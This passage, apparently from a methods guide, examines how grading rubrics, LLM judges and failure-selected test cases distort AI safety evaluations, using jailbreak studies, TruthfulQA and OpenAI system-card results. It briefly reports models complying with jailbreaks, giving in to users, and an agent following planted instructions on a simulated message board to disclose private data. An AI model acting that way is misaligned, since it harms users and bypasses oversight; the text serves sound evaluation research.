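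The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two of them, for example, at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

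In a safety evaluation, this kind of reinterpretation can lower the standard to match the model's behavior. Under Evaluation A's rubric, a reply fails if it gives up the correct answer. Someone who reads all 400 transcripts may find many replies that tell the user both answers have merit, and may come to see this as normal. If she then writes a rubric for Evaluation B under which a reply fails only if it adopts the user's answer outright, the failure rate will drop even though the assistant hasn't changed.

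Adding criteria based on failures in the old transcripts causes a different problem, because it biases the scorer towards the kinds of failure the team has already seen. Suppose the old and new assistants both give in to the user in 20% of cases. The old one always apologises and repeats the user's answer, so the team fills the new rubric with examples of this. The new one does the same in half of its failures, but in the other half it restates the correct answer and then advises the nurse to follow her own figure. If the judge catches 95% of the apologetic failures and 40% of the others, with no false alarms, the measured failure rates will be 19% for the old assistant and 13.5% for the new one. The new assistant will look safer only because some of its failures are of a kind the rubric doesn't cover well.

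Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested for drift by collecting criteria before and after showing participants outputs. Ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten people who had used such services and five language models wrote criteria from a prompt alone, then revised them after reading three replies. The people often added criteria for errors and gaps in those replies. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply had recommended them. All three groups also wrote criteria based on features already in the replies, such as clear headings and lists. The language models did little else at this stage and added no criteria for missing or faulty content, so a team that asks a model to draft B's rubric from A's transcripts will probably get criteria that describe what those transcripts already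 contain.

Both studies are small, and neither tested the revised criteria on a later model's outputs, so they don't show how much drift distorts a score. Shankar and colleagues still conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Nine people and 40 minutes are weak evidence for such a general claim, but teachers also often revise a marking scheme as they mark. The claim implies that a team can't avoid drift by writing the rubric before seeing any replies. The team can instead revise the rubric while grading development replies, then freeze it before the test. If the test replies contain an unforeseen kind of failure, the team can report those failures separately.

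### How far judges disagree

Most of the evidence on judges comes from jailbreak tests, which report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where this rate depended heavily on the judge. In one study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, which reversed which model appeared more vulnerable. In another study, a judge that searched for fixed phrases gave one attack a success rate of zero on every model, while a newer judge gave it up to 43%.

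In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used judges, from the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks, on 5,269,564 model outputs. The difference between the judges varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though all four models in the second comparison derived from Mistral 7B. Differences that depend on the model can change a ranking, and a large sample doesn't prevent this because the errors are systematic.

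These comparisons can't show which judge is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) therefore compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. The labellers rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study treated 3 or more as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified as few as 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests. It reached 58% for a larger Gemma model.

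The title overstates the problem for a whole test, because people labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. This saved much labelling, since most replies to attacks are refusals, but it left out the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. The study is more useful for judging how far to trust a positive verdict. By its counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages printed beside those counts.

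Several judges can make the same mistake, so taking a vote among them doesn't solve the problem. For some types of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Three of them were each right on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges misclassified. Agreement between A's old judge and B's new one is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

Some of these disagreements are about the definition of harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that requires usable instructions would disagree with them even when it applied its own standard correctly. A follow-up team can correct for a judge's errors if it has one definition of failure, but that won't reconcile results based on different definitions. If B's rubric counts hedging as failure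 and A's doesn't, the two evaluations measure different behaviour.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

With a fixed definition, two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The failure rate it reports combines the real failures it catches with its false alarms:

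observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this equation in slightly different notation. Solving it for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge in Evaluation A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed 20% failure rate corresponds to a true rate of 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. That is about 71 real failures among the 400 replies. The judge catches 64 of them and wrongly fails 16 of the other 329, which gives the 80 failures the team reported.

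Suppose the team replaces it with a stricter judge that has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99. On the same replies, the new judge catches about 50 real failures and raises 3 false alarms, giving a measured failure rate of 13.2%. If the team used the old judge for A and the new one for B, the failure rate would appear to fall by a third even if the assistant behaved identically in both.

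Keeping the old judge also distorts measured changes over time. If retraining cut the true failure rate from 17.6% to 5%, a drop of 72%, the reported rate would fall from 20% to about 9%, a drop of only 54%. The reported drop is smaller because false alarms make up a larger share of reported failures when real ones are rare. At a true rate of 5%, slightly more than half of the replies the judge marked as failures would be acceptable.

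The correction removes a bias but makes the estimate less precise. If people measured the judge's error rates on 50 real failures and 50 acceptable replies, the specificity of 0.95 would have a standard error of about 3 points. A specificity of 0.92 would lower the corrected rate from 17.6% to 14.6%, and 0.98 would raise it to 20.5%. Sensitivity matters less here because most replies are acceptable. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the corrected rate only to 18.8%. Under the earlier assumption about how similar the variants are, the standard error grows from 4.7 points for the raw 20% to about 6.3 for the corrected rate when all these uncertainties are included.

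The formula can also give an impossible negative rate. If the failure rate measured with this judge were 3%, below its false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected rate would be −2.4%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no corrected rate. If a judge labels 58% of a balanced set correctly, the denominator is only 0.16, so any error in the observed rate becomes about six times as large in the corrected rate.

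*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirm. For Evaluation A, people would confirm 64 of 80, which gives 16%. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the 7 real failures the judge missed, so it will understate how often an assistant gives in. It is reasonable when the main concern is exaggerated attack success.

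### Error rates on new replies

A judge's error rates can change when only the style of the replies changes, so rates measured in one evaluation may not apply to a later one. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Know Thy Judge*. They had a language model rewrite 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed with all the original labels. HarmBench's judge missed 12% of the harmful replies in their original form and 36% of them as stories, while its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 14%.

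Their error rates make it possible to calculate what four judges would report for a model whose true failure rate is 20%:

| Judge | Original replies | Same replies as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.2% | 24.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 18.0% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| WildGuard | 29.2% | 22.4% |

Each error rate comes from only 50 replies, so small differences in the table mean little. Still, the same change of style would make a model look safer under three of the judges and more dangerous under LLaMA Guard. On the original replies, ShieldGemma's total is closest to the true 20%, even though it is the least accurate of the four judges, because its missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel out. A plausible total therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate.

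Using old error rates to correct results on new replies can be worse than making no correction. The true rate for the stories is 20%, and HarmBench's judge would give 24.0%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the original replies gives (0.24 + 0.78 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.78 − 1), or 3.0%, which is much further from the true rate.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each of two systems, both with a true failure rate of 50%. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its mistakes on the first are mostly missed failures and its mistakes on the second are mostly false alarms. In a similar real case, researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response it gave for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

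Retraining is meant to change an assistant's replies, so it is likely to change their style too. For example, the retrained assistant may be more polite when it refuses to back down, and A's judge may mistake the politeness for surrender. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to discover that a judge has stopped working, but too few to correct precisely for its errors.

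### A replication with a different judge

Chouldechova and colleagues faced the scorer problem when they repeated part of a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. The original study sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Plain requests, with one reply each, succeeded 31% of the time. The best jailbreak reached 88%, but it had about 50 attempts at each request and needed only one success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary widely, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. This suggested that the elaborate jailbreak did little better than repetition.

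The replication used a different judge, however, and Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable. They expected the two judges to agree on most replies. They may be right, but with 50 attempts per request, even rare false positives add up. If a judge has a specificity of 0.99 and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success for 39% of requests to a model that never complies. With a specificity of 0.999, the figure is 5%. A hand check of 100 replies could easily fail to distinguish these two judges.

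The comparison with the original 31% is safer, because a small change of judge is unlikely to account for such a large difference, and the extra attempts are an obvious explanation. But the 5-point gap between repetition and the best jailbreak could come entirely from the difference between the judges. To find out, someone would have to run the new judge on the original study's replies.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how repeated attempts can change a ranking. The Best-of-N attack in the paper makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. Evaluation B would have a milder version of this problem if the team allowed five attempts per case and counted any failure. If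 the judge had a specificity of 0.95 and its mistakes were independent, an assistant that never gave in would appear to fail 23% of cases.

### Scoring both sets of replies with both judges

The team doesn't have to choose between the old judge and the new one. If it has saved A's replies, it can run both judges on both sets and have people label a sample of each. Suppose the results are as follows:

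| | Evaluation A's replies | Evaluation B's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, old judge | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate, new judge | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Old judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.65 and 0.95 |
| New judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.70 and 0.99 | 0.70 and 0.99 |
| Corrected failure rate | 17.6% | 25.0% |

A team that scored A with the old judge and B with the new one would report a slight improvement, from 20.0% to 18.3%, while a team that used the old judge for both would report no change. Using the new judge for both gives an increase of about 5 points, and the human labels put the true increase at about 7. The old judge missed this increase because it catches only 65% of the failures in B's replies. Without the labels, the team would know that the two judges gave different trends, but not which was correct.

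This design separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the replies. But finding out why the replies differ requires a bridge run, since B has new cases and perhaps a new assistant as well.

The human labels must be ones that nobody used to write or adjust either rubric. The labellers should work from one written definition of failure and see A's and B's replies in mixed order, without knowing which evaluation a reply came from or what either judge decided. Mixing the replies also limits the harm from criteria drift, because if the labellers become more lenient halfway through, the change will affect both evaluations about equally. The labellers may still need to revisit early labels, as several of Shankar and colleagues' participants did.

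If people label only the replies that a judge marked as failures, they can find its false alarms but not the failures it missed. For Evaluation A, the team might label a random 50 of the 80 replies that the old judge marked as failures and a random 100 of the 320 that it passed. If people confirm 40 of the 50 and find 2 real failures among the 100, the estimated number of real failures is 64 + 6.4 = 70.4 of the 400, or 17.6%, with no need for the correction formula. The 6.4 is sensitive to small changes, since one more failure among the 100 would add 3.2 to the total.

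The team should label more of the replies on which the two judges disagree, because these show what changed between the rubrics. It also has to check some replies that both judges passed, since both can miss the same problem. It must then weight each group by its actual size, or the extra disagreements will make both judges look less accurate than they are.

Sometimes the team can't fill in the whole table. If the provider has withdrawn the old judge model, the team can still score A's saved replies with the new judge and compare A and B on that scale. If nobody saved A's replies, the team needs the old judge to score B and has to rely on whatever is known about that judge's accuracy on A. With only 400 replies in each evaluation, the team could also ask people to label all 800 and use the judges only as a check. This may take less work than settling disagreements about the judges, though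 it would be impractical for the five million outputs that Beyer and colleagues compared.

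## Choosing new cases because earlier models failed them

Evaluation B would be unfair if the team filled it with cases the old assistant had failed, even if the scorer never made a mistake. Many hard benchmarks begin this way. A team collects a large pool of candidate cases, runs an existing model (called the adversary model) on them and keeps the ones it fails.

Cases chosen because the adversary failed them include some it failed by chance and some it usually fails. Rerunning the adversary on them corrects for the chance failures, but a different model may not share the adversary's weaknesses, so comparing the two on these cases can be unfair to the adversary even with new scores.

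### One thousand candidates for Evaluation B

Suppose the team writes 1,000 candidate cases, each with its own scenario, and scores every reply without error. Each case has a failure probability, the share of a very large number of runs in which the old assistant would fail it. Suppose these probabilities follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They then average 20%, with about a third of the cases below 10% and about 6% above 50%.

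The team runs the old assistant once on each case, keeps the 200 or so that it fails, and discards the rest. The old assistant's failure rate on the new set is therefore 100% in that run, whatever its failure rate in general.

If the team runs the 200 cases again, the old assistant fails only about 67 of them, or 33.3%. A case with a failure probability of 60% was six times as likely to enter the set as one with 10%, so the set is harder than the pool. But it also contains many cases that the assistant usually passes. The Beta distribution makes the calculation short. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), and each observed failure adds 1 to a. The cases in the new set therefore follow Beta(2,4), which has an average of 2/6. For any other distribution, the rule is:

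failure rate on a rerun = average + variance / average

Here the variance of the failure probabilities is 0.0267, which gives 0.20 + 0.0267 / 0.20, or 0.333 again. If every case had a failure probability of exactly 20%, the variance would be zero and the failure rate on the rerun would return to 20%, because chance alone would have determined which cases failed the first time. If the assistant always gave the same reply to the same prompt, every failure would recur and the rate would stay at 100%.

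On a second run, the old assistant would fail 16.7% of the 800 discarded cases, or about 133, even though it passed them all the first time. That is twice as many as it would fail in the new set of 200, so anyone who relied on the new set to identify the assistant's weaknesses would miss most of them.

### A new assistant that looks safer

Suppose the team tests a new assistant that also fails 20% of the pool on average, but whose weaknesses are unrelated to the old assistant's. It would fail about 20% of the 200 cases. A team that compared this with the selection run would report a fall in the failure rate from 100% to 20%. A more careful team would rerun the old assistant and report a fall from 33.3% to 20%. Both comparisons are wrong, because the two assistants are equally safe on the pool. The second difference is about three times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test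 would wrongly indicate an improvement. A new assistant that failed 25% of the pool would look safer than the old one despite being less safe.

The team might try to exclude flukes by keeping only cases that the old assistant fails repeatedly. The set then becomes harder for the old assistant, but no harder for the new one:

| Selection rule | Cases kept | Old assistant on a rerun | New assistant |
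|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20.0% | 20% |
| Fails the only run | 200 | 33.3% | 20% |
| Fails two runs out of two | 67 | 42.9% | 20% |
| Fails three runs out of three | 29 | 50.0% | 20% |

Stricter selection removes the effect of luck, but it also tailors the set of cases more closely to one assistant. When selection uses three runs, the misleading gap grows from about 13 points to 30.

Real assistants usually share some weaknesses, which makes the test unfair in a different way. Suppose a newer assistant from the same developer has the same failure probability as the old one on 80% of the cases and an unrelated probability on the rest. A rival company's assistant matches the old one on only 20% of the cases. Both fail 20% of the whole pool, but on the 200 selected cases the newer assistant fails about 30.7% and the rival's 22.7%. A customer who used this test to choose between them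 would prefer the rival's assistant only because it has less in common with the adversary.

### Filters built from 18 adversary models

The same bias appears in experiments with real models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models in turn as the adversary. The models are tiny by current standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the design is unusually good at separating chance failures from lasting weaknesses.

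They started with four existing tests. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA test common sense. They applied a modified version of a filter called AFLite to each test. The filter takes the adversary's internal representation of every question. It trains many simple classifiers on random samples of separate training questions and removes each test question that enough of the classifiers answer correctly. It repeats this until a round removes few questions. The remaining questions are hard to answer using the adversary's representation.

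Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. A model usually fell several places when the filter used the same base model, unless it was already near the bottom, and none rose.

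Bad luck in the selection run can't explain these falls, because Phang and colleagues trained the models they tested separately from the copies they used for filtering. Their test was closer to the rerun in Evaluation B, yet the disadvantage remained. Some of the general reshuffling of ranks may still be noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. On the two common-sense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

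Phang and colleagues also examined two tests whose questions people had written while trying to fool a model. In one of them, ANLI, RoBERTa-Large was the model they tried to fool in the last two of three rounds. It scored well below chance on both, while most other models scored around chance. Phang and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, not proof of it, because their comparison included only two of the models that the question writers had tried to fool.

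### Contested labels and scoring mistakes

Choosing cases that earlier models failed also selects for cases with doubtful answers. For MNLI and SNLI, five people labelled each question, and the original researchers kept those on which at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues found that labellers had agreed less on the questions selected using stronger models. They couldn't tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, a comparison between models would depend heavily on the questions whose answers people dispute most.

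A safety test has the same problem when its scorer makes mistakes. In the earlier example, Evaluation A's judge wrongly failed 16 of 400 replies. Those 16 were 4% of all replies but 20% of the 80 marked as failures. If the team built Evaluation B from those 80 cases, its initial share of scoring mistakes would be five times as high as in Evaluation A. Rerunning the assistant might not help, because a judge that wrongly fails one polite refusal will probably fail similar ones too.

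OpenAI found a problem of this kind in its own tests. On the hate category of its hard test set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but its policies allow such translations. A team that selects cases earlier models failed should therefore check those cases by hand, along with a sample of the passes.

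### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

Published scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, show how selection can affect a comparison between two models. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the test's questions in two stages. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. They removed those it consistently answered correctly across several random samples, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they included without testing them on the model.

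People graded each answer for truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues give average scores for the whole test and for the unfiltered questions, so a reader can calculate the filtered averages:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (the adversary) | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| GPT-3 175B, told to avoid myths | 0.58 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
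| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 | +0.02 |

GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model of similar design, nearly tie on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-3 scores about 10 points lower than GPT-J on the filtered ones. Over the whole test, GPT-J leads by 0.261 to 0.209, and nearly all of that lead comes from questions that stayed in the test because GPT-3 got them wrong. The filtered questions don't seem to be harder for every model, since UnifiedQA does slightly better on them.

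The second row suggests that selection can also fit a test to one prompt. Lin and colleagues filtered the questions using GPT-3 with a standard question-and-answer prompt. The difference almost disappears when the same model is given a different prompt, which tells it to avoid common myths and to answer "I have no comment" unless it is certain. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the prompt raises scores on both kinds of question.

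The best-known finding from TruthfulQA is that larger models were generally less truthful. On all 817 questions, the scores of four GPT-3 models fall steadily with size, from 0.330 to 0.209. On the unfiltered questions, the scores from smallest to largest model are 0.378, 0.316, 0.258 and 0.284, so the largest model is no longer the worst. Scores still decline overall, and they also decline with size in GPT-J's model family, which was not used in the filtering. The finding therefore looks sound, but the filter made the trend more regular.

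Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after seeing how GPT-3 failed, and designed them to draw out false answers. The questions are a useful comparison for the filtered ones, but they aren't a random sample of what people ask, so the 0.28 doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 would answer truthfully in ordinary use.

### What an absolute score can show

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on cases chosen because a model failed them are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any mistakes, someone can build a test from them on which it scores zero. Models similar enough to it will also do badly on that test, whatever their ability. Because people disagree about some labels, someone could even build a test on which a careful person scored zero.

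This argument applies fully to Evaluation B's 100% in the selection run. Given enough candidate cases, an assistant that failed one in five and an assistant that failed one in a thousand could both produce that score. The argument applies less to the 33.3% on the rerun, which depends on how the assistant behaves. But a reader can't convert 33.3% into a general failure rate without knowing how many candidates the team tried and how many the assistant failed.

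Readers often miss how the cases were chosen when one paper cites another's results. Bowman found papers that cited results on ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning that ANLI's writers had searched for questions a model would fail. He worries that such claims damage researchers' credibility. Someone who runs a system and sees it work well has little reason to believe a sweeping claim that it fails, and may then dismiss accurate warnings from the same people. Safety researchers face this risk whenever they present the failure rate on a hard test set as the failure rate in use.

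Bowman leaves open whether test sets built this way can compare models fairly. The results from AFLite and TruthfulQA suggest that the least trustworthy score in such a comparison is that of the model used to select the cases, followed by the scores of closely related models.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI still chooses test cases because earlier models failed them. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra includes the Production Benchmarks, a set of cases that existing models didn't yet handle well. The conversations in the Production Benchmarks also have more turns than those in OpenAI's older tests, so a lower score doesn't come from the choice of failed cases alone.

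A hard test set built from old failures may miss new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares results on its hard set with a forecast for ordinary use, which OpenAI makes by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations. On the hard set, the failure rate for sexual content was 5.6% for GPT-5.5 and 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that series, but the forecast showed violations rising from 0.05% to 0.07%. Newer failures that the hard set doesn't cover would explain the difference. Chance might also explain it, because OpenAI tested several categories at a lenient 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests.

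A hard test set built from older models' failures should favor a newer model, and knowing this can help readers interpret a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the opposite in two categories. The failure rate on gore rose from 13.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 29.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the rate on sexual content rose from 14.3% to 19.4%. Both increases were statistically significant. Selecting cases that older models failed is unlikely to explain them, so they are more convincing than improvements of the same size would be.

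One of OpenAI's bias tests includes a numerical correction for selection. The test checks whether replies become more stereotyped when the user has a typically male or female name. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. It describes them as an order of magnitude harder than normal traffic and divides each model's score by 10. Dividing by 10 may be about right for GPT-4o-mini, but a model with different weaknesses needs a smaller correction. In the Evaluation B example, the old assistant's rerun rate of 33.3% is 1.67 times its true rate. Dividing the new assistant's 20% by 1.67 would give 12%, well below its true rate.

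OpenAI also tests resistance to jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts. Attacker models wrote these prompts under instructions to break earlier GPT models, which OpenAI notes is why lower refusal rates are expected for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data for Astra. This guards against Astra having been trained on that attacker's methods, but the prompts still targeted earlier models. OpenAI's other jailbreak test makes a fairer comparison, because its attackers adjust their strategy to the replies of whichever model they are testing. Astra did better than its predecessors on that test as well.

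### Editing a scenario until a model misbehaves

A team can also start with a scenario that a model handles well and rewrite it until the model fails. This resembles selection from a large pool, except that there is usually no record of the rejected versions. Suppose a writer starts with 100 scenarios and tries up to 10 versions of each, and every version has an independent 20% chance of making the model fail. She will find a failure in about 89 scenarios. If the chance is only 5%, she will still find one in about 40. In either case, she can publish a set in which the model failed every time. Real writers find failures more often than this, because they learn from each attempt which changes bring the model closer to failing.

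To say anything about how often the failures occur, the writer also has to report how many scenarios she started with and how many versions she tried. With no limit on attempts, she would need an average of 5 versions per failure at the 20% rate and 20 at the 5% rate. The number of versions per failure is therefore more informative than the failure rate on the finished set, if she sets the limit in advance and records every attempt. She can also use it to compare two assistants fairly if she searches equally hard against each. Reusing scenarios she edited against the old assistant would give the new one an advantage.

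In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra, an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI says it "repeatedly revised" the scenario to elicit this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples, and Astra followed them in none. If the developers watched Sol while revising the scenario, it fits Sol's weaknesses and the comparison favours Astra. Either way, the 52% doesn't estimate how often an agent would follow a stranger's instructions in ordinary work.

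OpenAI also has evidence from a less selective set of tasks that Astra behaves better. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This supports the finding that Astra did better than Sol on the message board, but the simulation covers many kinds of misbehaviour, so it can't show how much the revisions affected that result.

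To estimate harm from an edited scenario, a team also needs to know how often the model fails the finished scenario on fresh runs and how often users meet a similar situation. The second rate is usually harder to find. If the model fails 60% of fresh runs and the situation arises in one conversation in 10,000, the situation leads to failures in about 0.006% of conversations.

### Selecting the best model instead of the worst cases

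People who choose the top model on a leaderboard face a related problem, the winner's curse. Every score contains some luck, and the model in first place probably had more good luck than most. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that this effect inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to that score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. Their method redraws the tasks at random many times, ranks the models again each time, and measures how far the winner's score in a redraw exceeds the same model's original score. It also identified a leading group of 13 models whose order couldn't be determined from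 the tasks.

In Evaluation B, by contrast, luck added almost 67 percentage points to the old assistant's failure rate. The winner's score averages luck over hundreds of tasks, whereas each selected case depends on a single run. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore roughly halves the winner's curse. Writing 10,000 candidates for Evaluation B instead of 1,000 would yield more failures, but the old assistant would still fail 100% of the selected cases in the selection run and 33.3% in the rerun.

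The two problems also need different remedies. To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. New tasks remove the winner's curse because nobody chose them for being easy for the winner. A rerun of Evaluation B uses the same cases, so the old assistant's lasting weaknesses remain overrepresented. New cases would remove that bias too, but the test would no longer be especially hard.

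The errors also run in opposite directions, since the winner's curse makes the leading model look better than it is and failure selection makes the adversary look worse. A study can contain both errors, for example if a developer picks the best of 20 retrained assistants on Evaluation B and then compares it with the old assistant on the same cases.

### Why teams still need selected failures

The strongest practical reason to select failures is that studying rare failures any other way requires a very large sample. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 produced harassment in 0.056% of conversation turns. If a developer made a change that halved this rate, they would need about 84,000 random turns from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. On a hard set where the failure rate falls from 18% to 9%, about 220 cases from each model would be enough.

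This saving requires that the change have the same proportional effect on both kinds of case. If developers have worked mainly on the failures in the hard set, the improvement may be much larger there than elsewhere. Even so, some failures are serious enough to study no matter how rarely they occur.

Teams also need known failures to check a repair, and they have to rerun the old assistant on the same cases for comparison. In the Evaluation B example, the unchanged assistant would pass about 133 of its 200 selected failures on a second run. A developer who retrained it and saw it pass 67% of those cases would have no evidence that the retraining had worked.

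OpenAI runs a similar test of factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged for errors. It reports both whether the new model repeats the flagged error and whether its reply contains any error. The second measure matters because the new model can avoid the flagged error but make a different one.

### Reruns, several adversaries and random samples

Running every model again on the finished set is the cheapest remedy. It replaces the old assistant's 100% with 33.3%, and it prevents teams from comparing a new score with an outdated one. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 failed 2.1% of its hard cases about violent wrongdoing. In July, it reported 6.0% for a more recent version of GPT-5.5 and 6.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the April figure would suggest that the failure rate had tripled, though it barely differs from the July figure for GPT-5.5. But a rerun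 doesn't remove the set's bias towards the adversary's weaknesses or repair cases that the scorer repeatedly gets wrong.

The team can also leave the adversary out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary's score to judge how difficult a set is. Without the adversary, the team can fairly compare two newer assistants that are equally unlike it. But an assistant closely related to the adversary will still be at a disadvantage, and the team can no longer compare old and new assistants, which most follow-ups are meant to do.

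Using several adversaries spreads the bias more evenly. Suppose the team runs three assistants with unrelated weaknesses on the 1,000 candidates and keeps the roughly 488 cases that at least one of them fails. On a rerun, each fails about 23.5%, compared with 20% for a new, unrelated assistant, so the misleading gap shrinks from 13.3 points to 3.5. If the three had identical weaknesses, each would fail about 30% and the gap would be 10 points, so adding closely related assistants reduces the gap much less.

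With three unrelated adversaries, the set is hardly more difficult than the original pool. The team could make it harder by keeping just the cases that all three fail, but only about 8 of the 1,000 would qualify. In practice, models share some weaknesses, so more cases would qualify, and many of them would be hard for new models too. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a varied group of adversaries, though they didn't test this. They note that it would take more resources and wouldn't fix the oversampling of contested labels, which happened with every adversary they tried.

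Of these remedies, only an unfiltered random sample gives a general failure rate. If the team draws 200 of the 1,000 candidates at random before running any model, both assistants will fail about 20% of them, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. The team can publish this result beside the one from the selected set to show how much of the apparent improvement depends on the selection. If the team has already run and filtered the whole pool, it can draw a random sample from the 800 cases that the old assistant passed. It then reruns both assistants on the failed cases and on this sample, and weights the results 20% and 80% respectively. For the old assistant, this gives 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.8 × 16.7%, or 20%.

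A random sample is poor at finding rare failures. With a failure rate of 0.056%, a sample of 200 has an 89% chance of containing no failures. A random sample also represents only the pool it came from, so if the team's 1,000 candidates are more forceful than everyday pushback, the sample will be too.

Since piloting the approach with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has reported estimates from ordinary traffic alongside results from its hard set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled ChatGPT conversations without images or audio from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. When it tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the estimates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of about 1.2. The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies come from its predecessor. Even this sample therefore depends partly on an older model's outputs, although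 nobody chose the conversations because that model had failed in them.

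## Matching new cases to the difficulty of the old ones

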